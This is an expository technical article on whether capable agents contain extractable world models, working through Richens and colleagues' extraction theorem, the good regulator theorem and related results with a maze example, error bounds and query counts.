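# Extracting a predictor from a capable agent: can learned heuristics be decoded into a world model?

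## What it means for an agent to contain a predictor

In artificial intelligence research, an agent chooses actions to bring about some outcome, as a chess program does when it plays a move. A predictor takes a situation and an action and returns the probabilities of what follows. Anyone with a good predictor can build an agent by adding a few lines of code that try each available action on the predictor, score the forecasts, and carry out the action that scores best. The reverse claim is that a capable agent must contain a predictor of its environment, which other people could extract and use for their own purposes.

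If a programmer wrote an agent around a predictor, the agent trivially contains one, and the programmer can point to it in the code. Many strong agents are instead neural networks that developers trained by repeatedly rewarding success, without ever writing a forecasting step. Such a network might contain a predictor, or it might run on heuristics, which are learned rules that link features of a situation directly to an action without computing what the action leads to. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists what could be going on inside a capable language model, including a loose collection of heuristics and a predictive model of the world. Good performance alone does not settle which description is right.

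### A maze with one icy square

An example with six squares is enough to define the terms. A robot starts in square A and aims to reach the exit at C in as few moves as possible.

| A | B (ice) | C (exit) |
|---|---|---|
| D | E | F |

On each turn the robot moves north, south, east or west. A move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. Every other move works as intended, except that a robot heading east from the ice at B arrives at C with probability 0.8 and slides down to E with probability 0.2.

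These facts make up the transition function, written P(s'|s,a), which gives the true probability of each next state s' given the current state s and the action a. Here P(C|B, east) = 0.8 and P(B|A, east) = 1. A world model is an approximation of the transition function. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a model P̂ as having error at most ε if |P̂(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a)| ≤ ε. If a model estimates P(C|B, east) as 0.75, that estimate is off by 0.05. The next square depends only on the current square and the move, so one-step predictions are enough to predict the outcomes of longer plans. For example, going east twice from A reaches C with probability 1 × 0.8 = 0.8.

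A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed, and its goal if it receives one, to an action. The best policy for reaching C is to move east from A, B, D and E, and north from F.

A search over the world model produces that policy. If a robot at B goes east, it uses one move and has a 0.2 chance of needing two more (E to F, F to C), for an average of 1.4 moves. Going north wastes a move against the wall, which raises the average to 2.4. The averages for south and west are 3 and 3.4. The robot therefore goes east and repeats the calculation wherever it lands. The search uses only the world model's forecasts, scores based on the goal, and a loop.

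### Knowing where one is and knowing what a move does

A record that the robot is in B is a state representation, which is easy to mistake for a world model. If somebody lays a rubber mat over the ice so that moving east from B always works, P(C|B, east) rises from 0.8 to 1, but the record "in B" does not change. Finding the robot's position in a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, therefore does not show whether the network also represents how the ice affects the robot's moves.

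Writers use "world model" for both things. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on the term and describes two overlapping uses, one about understanding the present situation and the other about predicting what happens next. It traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" on which they can try out actions before taking them. Richens and colleagues reserve the term for predictive models. The reverse claim requires this narrower meaning, because the search at B depended on forecasts for three moves the robot never made.

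A robot on the best policy never goes west from B. A network that learns only from recordings of this robot can predict every next square as well as the ice allows and still have no information about what going west there would do. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model of the environment (observations given actions), a model of the agent (actions given observations), and a model of the two running together.

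The worked example is equivalent to a hidden coin. One action tosses the coin again, the other leaves it alone, and after each action the agent gets an unreliable reading of which side is up. An agent that can leave the coin alone indefinitely can keep collecting readings and reach infinitely many degrees of confidence, so a model that covers every possible course of action needs infinitely many states. A controller that never leaves the coin alone more than twice in a row reaches only finitely many of those states. A small model found inside such an agent could therefore describe only the agent's own routine and be of little use for predicting the effects of other actions.

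### Where the reverse claim came from

People often cite Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 "good regulator" theorem as proof that controlling a system requires a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator follows a deterministic policy. That policy might assign the same action to every state, which would make it a poor model of the system.

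In AI safety, the claim grew out of a phone and email argument between Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the programmer Jaan Tallinn over whether a very capable AI has to act at all. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) begins with Karnofsky's suggestion that if a computer can calculate what the world will look like after different actions, its designers can have it report the answer and stop there. Within days, Tallinn objected that connecting a "trivial 'master' program" to such a predictor would create a powerful optimizer. This is the forward direction, and Karnofsky later called it probably correct. Karnofsky's pseudocode, in an email of 18 May, uses the same search as the maze example. It runs a prediction function on every possible action, scores each outcome, and reports the action with the best score.

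On 25 May, Tallinn turned the question around and asked whether a planner of this kind would need a "full blown oracle under its hood" to count as generally intelligent. If an oracle could answer questions that the planner could not, even implicitly, the planner would predict badly wherever those questions mattered. Karnofsky, who had always thought of the planner as a form of oracle, was not sure what the phrase meant. A month later he wrote that a computer comparing several courses of action has to work out what each would lead to before carrying any of them out. This is as close as the exchange comes to the reverse claim.

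The maze shows the gap in that inference. Suppose a robot follows a single rule: go east if no wall blocks the way, otherwise go north. It makes the same moves as the best policy from every square, yet it never compares courses of action. Karnofsky's reasoning covers agents that do compare them, and the dispute is over whether a capable agent has to.

In a 2012 passage quoted in *Superintelligence 16*, a reading-group post on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Karnofsky wrote that a "tool" and an "agent" both calculate the best action. The tool then presents the calculation to a user, while the agent executes the action. He held that programmers can switch between the two wherever the calculation is a distinct, "separable" step, which he took to be true of nearly all modern software. That assumption is much less safe for a network that learned to act by trial and error.

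The replies mostly argued about safety and did not dispute that condition. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* uses the same two steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, renamed the proposal a "planning Oracle". Bostrom came closer to claiming that the conversion works in both directions. According to *Superintelligence 15*, from the same reading group, he held that oracles (which answer questions), genies (which carry out commands) and sovereigns (which pursue their own long-range objectives) could more or less emulate one another, and that a genie could describe what it was about to do. Paul Christiano was more careful about the starting point. Arbital's *The state of the steering problem* treats a very powerful predictor and a reinforcement learner (a system that learns from reward) as separate cases with separate candidate solutions. An efficient, general method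 of extraction would make that separation much less important.

Richens and colleagues provide an argument missing so far, that even an agent with no separable forecasting step must contain a predictor. Their theorem shows how to recover the transition function from the choices of any agent that does well enough on a wide range of multi-step goals. They contrast this with the view of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who held in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal one.

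### Determined, readable, used

"Contains" can stand for three different claims, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

A policy may determine a model mathematically, meaning that the agent's choices are compatible with only one transition function, within a small error. A proof can establish this under certain assumptions. Richens and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind, but they state that it does not show that the agent uses the model to plan.

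Even if an agent contains a world model, extracting it may not be feasible. The product of two large primes determines both primes, yet finding them may take more computing than anybody has. The claim here is that a feasible decoder exists, meaning a procedure that turns an agent's behaviour, value estimates (its estimates of future reward) or activations into a world model or into answers about the world. Testing that claim requires running the decoder and comparing its output with transitions that were not used to fit it. A proof helps if it comes with an algorithm, as the one by Richens and colleagues does, but success in a small simulated environment is little evidence of how much computing a large one would require. If the decoder is a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from the activations, the modelling may have happened in the probe rather than in the agent.

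Another question is whether the agent uses its model. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) defines planning as interacting with a simulator or a world model to inform the choice of later actions, and an agent that plans in this sense uses its model. Watching the robot walk to C cannot establish that it plans, because a planner and a robot with the east-then-north rule take the same route. Researchers have to alter the activations that seem to represent the ice and see whether the robot's choices change as they would if the ice itself had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that using such tests to prove that an agent has a world model at all risks circularity, since anyone who expects sensible behaviour after the alteration has come close to assuming a causal model at the start.

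An agent can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. For example, a planner could print the best move for every situation under thousands of different goals, many of them with several steps, and a second robot could act only by looking up moves in the printout. If the goals are of the right kind, then by the theorem the printout determines the 0.8 success rate on the ice to a close approximation, but the second robot never calculates with it. In contrast, a planner with the single goal C uses the 0.8 to calculate its figure of 1.4 moves, but nobody could recover the 0.8 from its moves, because the best moves toward C are the same for every success rate on the ice strictly between 0 and 1.

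### Three quantities, any two of which bear on the third

Environment, goal and policy constrain one another, and Richens and colleagues arrange three kinds of inference around them as a triangle.

| Procedure | Starts from | Infers |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | environment and goal | policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | environment and policy | goal |
| Model extraction | policy and goal | environment |

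In the maze, planning takes the floor plan, the ice and the exit, and returns the five best moves. Inverse reinforcement learning takes the floor plan and the moves, and returns a guess at the robot's goal. Model extraction takes the moves and the goal, and tries to reconstruct the floor.

The two backward inferences usually have several possible answers. For example, a reward for reaching C quickly and a penalty for each move spent elsewhere lead to the same behaviour, so observing the behaviour doesn't reveal which one applies. Earlier work had shown that inverse reinforcement learning can fully determine the reward only from optimal policies in several environments. Richens and colleagues find that, similarly, determining the environment requires the agent's policy for several goals. Their theorem therefore concerns goal-conditioned agents, which receive a goal as input and can take many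 different ones.

The extracted model depends on what we assume about the agent. If the agent succeeds in the real environment, extraction yields the real dynamics. Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that acts almost optimally according to its own model, which may be wrong. In that case, their algorithm returns the agent's model, including its mistakes.

### Why people want the predictor

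One reason to extract a predictor is to check an agent's plans before it carries them out. Richens and colleagues list several safety proposals that need an accurate model of the environment to do this, and note that agents may become capable in environments that people cannot yet model. A model taken from the agent would improve as the agent did. However, the forecast must still be conveyed to a person. *Superintelligence 15* points out that any preview of a large and complicated future leaves out nearly everything, and a system that has misjudged its user's values may not know which details to mention.

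People would also like to ask questions without letting an agent act. Hubinger and colleagues describe uses for a predictor that involve no planning. For example, one could supply the observation that a researcher has started a project and read off the results predicted for a year later. One could try to build such a predictor directly, but *Superintelligence 16* notes that if people are slow and scarce compared with machines, there is strong commercial pressure to automate decisions too. The systems available to extract a predictor from may therefore be agents. Tallinn's point about the master program applies equally to an extracted predictor, since whoever holds it can add the loop back.

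The remaining motive is to find out what the agent knows. An agent may have picked up regularities that its overseers have missed, and an extracted model would let them look for these directly. A forecast of observations may not be enough for that. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that a predictor of camera images can hold facts about the scene that the images will never show.

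## What a policy for one goal reveals about its environment

Many machines that choose actions have a single goal, like a thermostat that holds one temperature or a program trained only to win at chess. If such a machine contains a predictor, it would have to be because doing even one job well requires learning how its surroundings work. The maze robot casts doubt on this, since its best moves toward C are the same whether the ice at B holds 1% or 99% of the time. Even so, researchers have been trying to prove some version of the idea since 1970.

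### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded from their theorem that a brain, as the regulator of its owner's survival, must form models of its environment.

Their setting has three parts. The system is in a random state s, the regulator responds with an action r, and the two together fix an outcome z = ψ(r, s). In a heated room, s is the weather, r is the heater setting and z is the indoor temperature. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it makes the entropy of the outcome as small as possible:

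H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Entropy is zero if the outcome never varies, and it grows as the outcomes spread out.

The proof begins with a regulator that, in some state s, sometimes picks an action leading to outcome z₁ and sometimes an action leading to z₂. Shifting probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one always lowers the entropy, so this regulator could do better by dropping the action that leads to the rarer one. So in the best regulator, every action used in state s leads to the same outcome. Choosing among such actions at random has no benefit, and Conant and Ashby call it unnecessary complexity. The simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in a given state, so its action is a function of the state, r = h(s), which they call a model.

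Alfred Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) works through a case with three equally likely states. A regulator that chooses its action by coin toss in one of them gets one outcome with probability 5/6 and another with probability 1/6, so the outcome has an entropy of about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always takes the better action in that state, the outcome never varies and the entropy falls to zero.

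The mathematics is correct, but h is only a policy and contains no forecast. Richens and colleagues object that it may be constant. Suppose the room is so well insulated that the heater alone determines the temperature. The regulator with the lowest entropy then leaves the heater on one setting, whatever the weather. By Conant and Ashby's definition, this heater models the weather. A good regulator also need not keep the room comfortable. Harwood borrows Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F and still counts as a good regulator.

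John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) adds that the proof assumes the regulator is given the exact state s, so a regulator that just copies s to its output would also count as a model. Conant and Ashby had already conceded that "model" has so many possible definitions that one could seemingly make almost any such claim true by adjusting the definition, but they thought their own case was still worth stating.

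### Storing information before the goal arrives

Wentworth first hides the state S from the regulator, which sees only some evidence X and tries to maximize expected utility. If two pieces of evidence support the same probabilities for S, the same action is best for both, so the simplest optimal regulator behaves as if it first worked out P(S|X) and then acted on that alone. Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves the same for regulators that minimize entropy, and stresses that these results concern only inputs and outputs; a lookup table with the right entries would satisfy them.

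Wentworth splits the information into two rounds to show that the regulator must contain a model. The regulator first sees X and stores a summary M. It then sees Y, which determines the task, and has to act on M and Y alone.

Suppose the maze robot inspects the ice in the morning and writes itself a note, which is all it will have left of the morning by the afternoon. In the afternoon it can either try the ice once and earn one point if it holds, or take t points for certain. If the inspection supports a probability p that the ice will hold, the robot should try it whenever p is greater than t. If t is always 0.5, the note only needs to record whether p is greater than 0.5. If t might be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, the note has to record which of four ranges p falls in. If t could be any number between 0 and 1, the note has to record p exactly, because for any two values of p the robot should choose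 differently at some value of t.

Wentworth's proof generalizes this. If two pieces of evidence lead to different beliefs about S, some task calls for different actions, so the summaries must differ. If they lead to the same belief, a regulator that stores as little as possible gives them the same summary. M therefore corresponds one-to-one with P(S|X). This requires four conditions:

- the regulator makes optimal decisions;
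- information arrives in more than one round;
- the regulator stores no more than it needs;
- for any two different beliefs, some task calls for different actions.

This theorem is much better because M records what the evidence implies about the system. But a single-purpose agent does not meet the last condition. With one fixed offer, the note shrank to a yes or no, which is the decision made early. A trained network is also unlikely to store only the minimum information needed. And a one-to-one correspondence does not specify how the information is encoded, so a person who finds the note still has to work out how to read it.

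### Controllers that run without feedback

Conant and Ashby mostly set aside regulators that respond to errors, which they considered primitive. A cow that produces heat only after its blood has cooled is responding to an error, whereas a cow that senses cold air on its skin can act before the error happens. The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and W. M. Wonham published in 1976, is about regulators that respond to errors.

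A telescope follows a star across the sky, and its controller receives only the tracking error, the gap between where the telescope points and where the star is. When tracking is perfect, the error is zero, yet the telescope has to keep turning. The controller must therefore generate the motion itself, with an internal mechanism that moves as the star does. Wonham (2018) states the general assumptions behind this argument: the system is internally stable, regulation is perfect, the controller works from error feedback, and the outside signal is detectable, which roughly means that the feedback effectively couples the controller to that signal.

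This mechanism is closer to a predictor than the function h was, because it reproduces how something changes over time. But it reproduces only the star's motion, not what would happen if the telescope did something else, and P(s'|s,a) describes the effects of actions. The principle also covers the controller only while everything is going perfectly, so it leaves open what the controller encodes about the bad situations it has to recover from. In the more abstract version by Cai and Wonham, which *Distilling the Internal Model Principle* explains, the external system is deterministic, so it can't include a patch of ice that holds 80% of the time.

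Some readers suspect that the theorem assumes its own conclusion. Harwood's *The Internal Model Principle* summarizes the abstract version roughly this way: if two systems evolve together and one of them runs autonomously, they match at some level of coarse description. One may then call the autonomous system a controller and the match a model. When a commenter raised the suspicion of circularity, Harwood replied that it sounded about right, and that the further claim is that controllers doing their job naturally meet the assumptions.

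Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that both theorems define "internal model" far too permissively. One counterexample is a radioactive rock on a coast where high and low waves alternate every hour. The first wave moves the rock permanently, up the beach if the wave is high or to the seabed if it is low. The rock's fading radioactivity shows how much time has passed, so an observer can use it and the rock's position to deduce whether the current wave is high or low. The rock therefore meets the conditions for being a model of the waves. Thobani concludes that a real model has to make predictions that an agent can use to guide its behaviour. On this view, a match between two systems is not enough, and neither theorem shows that a good controller needs anything more.

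### Right about every next step

Richens and colleagues call an agent myopic if it accepts many goals but looks only one step ahead. Each goal is to be in one of a set of target states after the next action, and the agent picks the action most likely to get it there. They prove that even if the agent does this perfectly, from every state and for every possible set of targets, its policy need not determine any entry of the transition function. The tightest error bound that anyone can derive from the policy is 1, which rules nothing out because probabilities run from 0 to 1.

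The proof constructs the agent from a table. For every state and every set of targets, the table lists one best action, and the agent looks it up, so its behaviour contains no information beyond what is in the table. If actions make no difference, so that P(s'|s,a) is the same for every a, then all actions are equally good for any target, and any table is a table of best actions. The shared probability of moving from s to s' can still be anything from 0 to 1, so the table is compatible with every possible value of any given transition probability.

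This result does not depend on ties, because a small change to the maze removes them. On each turn, the changed maze works normally with probability 0.01. Otherwise, the robot's move has no effect and the robot lands on a square drawn from a fixed lottery. The lottery adds the same amount to every action's chance of hitting a target, so the actions rank exactly as they do in the real maze. P(C|B, east) is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.998 if the lottery always picks C and 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 if it never does, yet a robot with the correct table acts perfectly in both mazes.

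The problem is that these choices only compare one unknown probability with another. The robot with the note could compare p with a known number, the offer t. Goals with several steps can also provide a known number, for instance by making the agent bet on how often an action will work in n attempts. Richens and colleagues use this method to recover the transition function from agents with many longer goals.

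### Counting the bits in one policy

A policy can carry information about its environment without bounding any single probability. Suppose a state has two actions, a and b, and two possible next states, only one of which gives a reward. Let p_a and p_b be the chances that each action leads to the rewarded state. Before the agent acts, the pair (p_a, p_b) could be any point in the unit square. If an agent that maximizes its chance of reward on the next step picks a, then p_a is at least as large as p_b, which rules out half of the square and so gives one bit of information. But p_a could still be anything from 0 to 1.

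Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, extend this count to any environment with n states and m actions. The reward function can assign any numbers to the states as long as they are not all equal. The agent sees the state and follows a fixed rule without memory or randomness, so it has mⁿ possible policies. An observer starts with a uniform prior over all possible transition functions, then learns which policy is optimal.

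The derivation needs two facts. The first is that almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy. For any two policies, the difference in expected reward is a real analytic function of the transition probabilities, and such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume, much as a curve has no area. It can't be zero everywhere, because in some environments one policy goes to the best state while the other lands on a random one. The environments where two policies tie therefore take up no volume and don't affect the count.

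The other fact is that any two policies are optimal in equal volumes of environments, which follows from a symmetry. Suppose the policies disagree only in state A, where the first goes east and the second goes south. Take any environment and swap the effects of those two actions in A. The second policy now produces exactly the results that the first used to produce, so if the first was optimal before the swap, the second is optimal after it. Swapping again restores the original environment, so the swap matches each environment where the first policy is optimal with exactly one where the second is. It also leaves volumes unchanged, because it only rearranges a list of probabilities. If the policies disagree in several states, the same argument works with a swap in each of them.

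If V is the volume of the whole space, each of the mⁿ policies has a share of V/mⁿ. Learning which one is optimal narrows the possibilities from V to that share:

log₂ V − log₂(V/mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits

The figure does not depend on the reward function. Harwood and colleagues prove that it is the same whether the agent maximizes its total reward over a fixed number of steps, its discounted future reward, or its average reward over time. On this measure, a far-sighted policy for one goal is exactly as informative as a short-sighted one.

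Richens and colleagues tested their extraction method on an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each of the 100 state-action pairs has 20 probabilities that sum to 1, so 19 of them are free to vary. That makes 1,900 free numbers.

| | Maze | 20-state environment |
|---|---|---|
| Possible policies, mⁿ | 4,096 | about 95 trillion |
| Information in the optimal policy, n log₂ m | 12 bits | about 46 bits |
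| Free transition probabilities, nm(n − 1) | 120 | 1,900 |

Recording one yes-or-no fact about each of the 1,900 numbers could take up to 1,900 bits. The policy supplies about 46 bits, or one for every 41 numbers.

The uniform prior describes an observer who knows nothing, not even that walls block movement. Harwood and colleagues show that the result also holds for any other prior that stays the same when the actions are relabeled, and that no prior can push the average above n log₂ m. The average can easily be lower. If the observer already knows the floor plan of the maze and is unsure only of the success rate on the ice, watching the robot supplies no information, instead of 12 bits, because the best moves toward C don't depend on that rate.

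The theorem covers only optimal agents. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information remains when a policy is slightly suboptimal, and whether the result extends to agents that have memory, act at random or see only part of the state.

### What an observer can recover

Each choice a single-purpose agent makes implies that, for its goal, the chosen action is at least as good as the alternatives. This comparison becomes useful when the observer already knows how good one of the options is. Suppose somebody opens a dry passage from B to C that takes exactly two moves. Crossing the ice takes 3 − 2p moves on average, where p is the success rate, so an optimal robot prefers the ice only if p is above 0.5. An observer who knows the rest of the floor plan and sees the robot choose the ice learns that p is at least 0.5. To narrow p down further, the observer would have to change the length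 of the passage or the robot's goal and watch again.

Without that background knowledge, the observer can't derive a world model from the choices. The observer can't tell what a rejected action would have led to, only that it would have served this one goal no better. The observer also has no general way to predict how a plan for another goal would turn out, which is the main reason people want an extracted predictor. Value estimates can reveal more than choices, although different world models may imply the same values.

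These limits apply to what an agent's behaviour reveals. A robot that only heads for C might still have the entire floor plan in its activations, including the 0.8, and a decoder with access to them might be able to read it. But the robot's success at reaching C doesn't guarantee that the plan is there.

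## Reconstructing the environment from an agent's choices across many goals

The maze robot never had to compare the ice with known odds to pursue its single goal, so an observer could learn nothing from its moves about how often the ice holds. If an agent accepts many goals, the observer can set one that works as a bet on the ice, see which side the agent takes, and repeat this with different terms. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is good enough at goals of this kind, its choices determine every transition probability in its environment, up to a bounded error.

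### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its probabilities stay the same over time, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The agent always sees which state it is in. The maze meets these conditions as long as the robot can walk back out of C. Many ordinary places do not, such as a room with a vase that can break and that nobody can mend, because no action leads back to the unbroken state.

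The agent is goal-conditioned and deterministic, and its choices can depend on everything that has happened so far. A goal consists of steps, each of which requires a certain state or action now, on the next turn, or eventually. Steps can form a sequence, and a goal can join several sequences with "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs, each with the right result, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

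The agent must also be competent. For every goal ψ of depth n or less, it has to satisfy

P(agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × (best possible chance of achieving ψ)

where δ is the failure rate. If the best possible policy gets the machine repaired or reported 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 has to manage at least 60%. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about the agent's training or internal structure.

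### Ten attempts on the ice

Let the ice at B be worse than before, so that moving east reaches C with probability 0.3 and otherwise drops the robot at E. An observer who doesn't know the 0.3 puts the robot in D, picks a threshold k between 0 and 10, and sets this goal:

- move east first, then try the ice ten times and reach C at most k times; or
- move west first, then try the ice ten times and reach C more than k times.

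There is a wall to the west of D, so moving west wastes a turn, but the goal has no deadline and the waste costs nothing. After each attempt the robot walks back to B and tries again. It can always get back, and it can't influence what the ice does. The first move is therefore the only decision that matters, and it is a bet on X, the number of successes in ten attempts:

P(X = r) = [10! / (r!(10 − r)!)] × 0.3^r × 0.7^(10−r)

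| Threshold k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | west |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | west |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | west |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | east |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | east |
| 5 | 0.953 | 0.047 | east |

From there up to k = 10, the best move is always east. The robot's first move switches at k = 3, and Richens and colleagues call this switching point k*. It is the median of X, and the median of a binomial distribution is always within 1 of its mean, which is the number of attempts times p. Dividing k* by the number of attempts therefore estimates p, here as 3/10 = 0.3. The estimate is exactly right only by luck, since a perfect robot switches at 3 for any p between about 0.26 and 0.35.

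Richens and colleagues' published algorithm subtracts a half before dividing, which gives (3 − 0.5)/10 = 0.25. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a version that also works for agents that choose at random. It adds up the probability of betting on "more than k" over all the thresholds, subtracts a half, and divides by the number of attempts. The perfect robot always makes that bet at k = 0, 1 and 2 and never at higher thresholds, so the sum is 3 and the estimate is again 0.25. The half comes from an error analysis for large numbers of attempts. With only ten attempts, subtracting it makes the estimate worse, because 0.25 lies just outside the range of values that fit the robot's choices. With fifty attempts, it shifts the estimate by only 0.01.

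Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole transition function. The observer only needs the first move the policy returns for each goal, so the robot never has to go onto the ice.

### How large the error can be

An imperfect robot may switch at a slightly wrong threshold. With δ = 0.5, it can take the worse bet only if that bet is at least half as likely to pay off as the better one. At k = 2 it could bet on "at most" (0.383 against 0.617), and at k = 3 it could stay with "more than" (0.350 against 0.650). At k = 1 and k = 4 the worse bet is less than half as likely to pay off, so the robot must take the better one. It therefore switches at 2, 3 or 4, and k*/10 lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

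The theorem turns this reasoning into a bound for every transition:

|P̂(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a)| ≤ √[ 2P(s'|s,a)(1 − P(s'|s,a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Here n is the depth of the goal, not the number of attempts. The first move is one step, and each attempt adds two (go east from B, then land in the right kind of square), so a depth of 101 allows 50 attempts. For the ice, the error at that depth is at most √(0.42/100), or about 0.065, for a perfect agent, and at most √(0.42/50), or about 0.092, for an agent with a failure rate of 0.5.

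Long goals can make up for poor performance. An agent with δ = 0.9 achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but the error bound returns to 0.065 once the goal depth reaches 1,001. For nearly perfect agents, Richens and colleagues prove that the error shrinks faster, as O(δ/√n) + O(1/n).

The bound is much weaker for rare events. An outcome with a probability below about 1.4% will more likely than not never happen in 50 attempts, so a perfect agent bets on "at most 0" and the observer estimates the probability as zero. The absolute error is tiny, but the extracted model treats an outcome that happens once in a hundred moves as impossible. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with a limited horizon isn't required to learn such transitions. Using the extracted model to check plans for rare accidents would require far deeper goals.

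### The experiment

Richens and colleagues randomly generated a test environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length.

The test used bets on streaks, which are simpler than the bets in the proof. For the ice, the observer first asks the robot to choose between one success and one failure. It picks the failure, so p is below a half. The observer then offers ten failures in a row (0.7¹⁰ = 0.028) against k successes in a row. One success (0.3) and two successes (0.09) are more likely than the ten failures, but three (0.027) are slightly less likely, so the robot switches to the failures at k = 3. Solving P^2.5 = (1 − P)^10, with the same half-step as before, gives an estimate of 0.28.

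The table gives the mean error of the recovered probabilities.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

Giving the agent more experience improves the reconstruction throughout. Asking about deeper goals helps up to a depth of about 50 and hardly at all after that, presumably because by then the algorithm is reproducing the agent's model of the environment, including its mistakes.

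It is hard to tell how good 0.031 is. Richens and colleagues describe their figure as an average over all combinations of state, action and outcome. The 20 probabilities for each state and action average 0.05, so guessing zero for all of them would give a mean error of 0.05, and the best result would be only a modest improvement on that. But two probability distributions over 20 outcomes can't differ by more than 0.1 on average, and the table contains values of 0.155 even at great depth. The average may therefore cover only the outcomes that can occur. Their probabilities average at least 0.2, so an error of 0.031 would then be small.

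Every agent failed some goals completely, with a regret of 1, at every depth tested. The theorem guarantees nothing for such agents, yet the recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate. This is possible because a small error in an agent's beliefs can cause near-total regret on a single goal. For example, an agent that believes p is 0.29 when it is really 0.30 will choose 300 failures in a row over 84 successes in a row, although the failures are about 350 times less likely. Its regret on that goal is above 99%. Richens and colleagues found that the mean error in the recovered probabilities depended on average regret rather than worst-case regret, and fell roughly as the inverse square root of the depth that an agent could handle at a low average regret.

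The experiment leaves out the most interesting case, a network trained by reward alone. Each agent instead estimated an explicit world model from its random walk and computed its bets from that model. The extraction algorithm used only the agents' choices, so the experiment is a fair test of the algorithm, but it is not evidence that a network trained by reward alone would pass the competence test or give answers that are as consistent.

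### How many queries it takes

An environment has |S| × |A| × |S| combinations of state, action and next state. If the observer tries every threshold, each combination needs about n queries, where n is the number of attempts per goal, so the total is of order n|A||S|². The 20-state environment has 2,000 combinations, so with 50 attempts per goal it needs about 100,000 queries. Richens and colleagues point out that a binary search over thresholds is much faster. It needs about six queries per combination, or about 12,000 in all.

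The main problem is that the number of combinations of state, action and next state grows with the square of the number of states. A room with 20 light switches and an action for pressing each one has 2²⁰ states, or about a million, and so about 22 trillion combinations. At a million queries per second, a binary search with six queries per combination would take about four years.

An observer who already knows that pressing a switch either works or does nothing needs to estimate only one probability per state and switch, which cuts the same search to about two minutes. But this shortcut assumes part of the model that the observer set out to extract, and a room with 100 switches still has too many states to search, about 10³⁰. In a large environment, the method is practical only for estimating particular transitions, such as the riskiest steps in a plan. An observer with access to an agent's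 value estimates can instead use P-learning, which *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) develops.

### Agents that choose at random

Many trained agents pick their actions with some randomness, which the original theorem excludes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to these agents, but only if their failure rate is below a half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin for every bet wins at least half as often as the best agent would, even though its choices contain no information about the environment.

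The guarantee is also weaker for a random agent. For the ice, with 50 attempts and a failure rate of 0.25, Cifuentes proves a bound of 0.131, compared with the original bound of 0.075 for a deterministic agent.

Cifuentes also shows that the observer can use much shorter goals. Written out in full, the goal about ten attempts joins 1,024 sequences with "or", one for each possible order of successes and failures, and a goal about fifty attempts joins about 10¹⁵. The streak bets join only two. Cifuentes proves that for deterministic agents with a failure rate below a half, streak bets recover the probabilities with an error of order log n/n. For a fixed failure rate above zero, this improves on the original theorem, where the error shrinks only as 1/√n. The error shrinks faster because the chance of a streak falls by a constant factor with every extra attempt, so a given failure rate moves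 the switching point by only a few attempts, however long the streaks are.

This precision requires the agent to choose well between events that it will practically never see. For example, the chance of fifty failures in a row on the ice is about 1 in 55 million. If the agent chose badly between such events, no realistic amount of training by reward would correct it. The counting bets don't have this problem, since one side always has a chance of at least a half.

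### Agents that are good only on average

The experiment suggested that average regret matters more than the worst case, and Nayebi proves a theorem along these lines. It needs only a bound δ̄ on the agent's regret averaged over all the counting bets, and it allows random choices. The mean error of the estimates is then at most

t/√n + δ̄/c + (a term of order 1/n)

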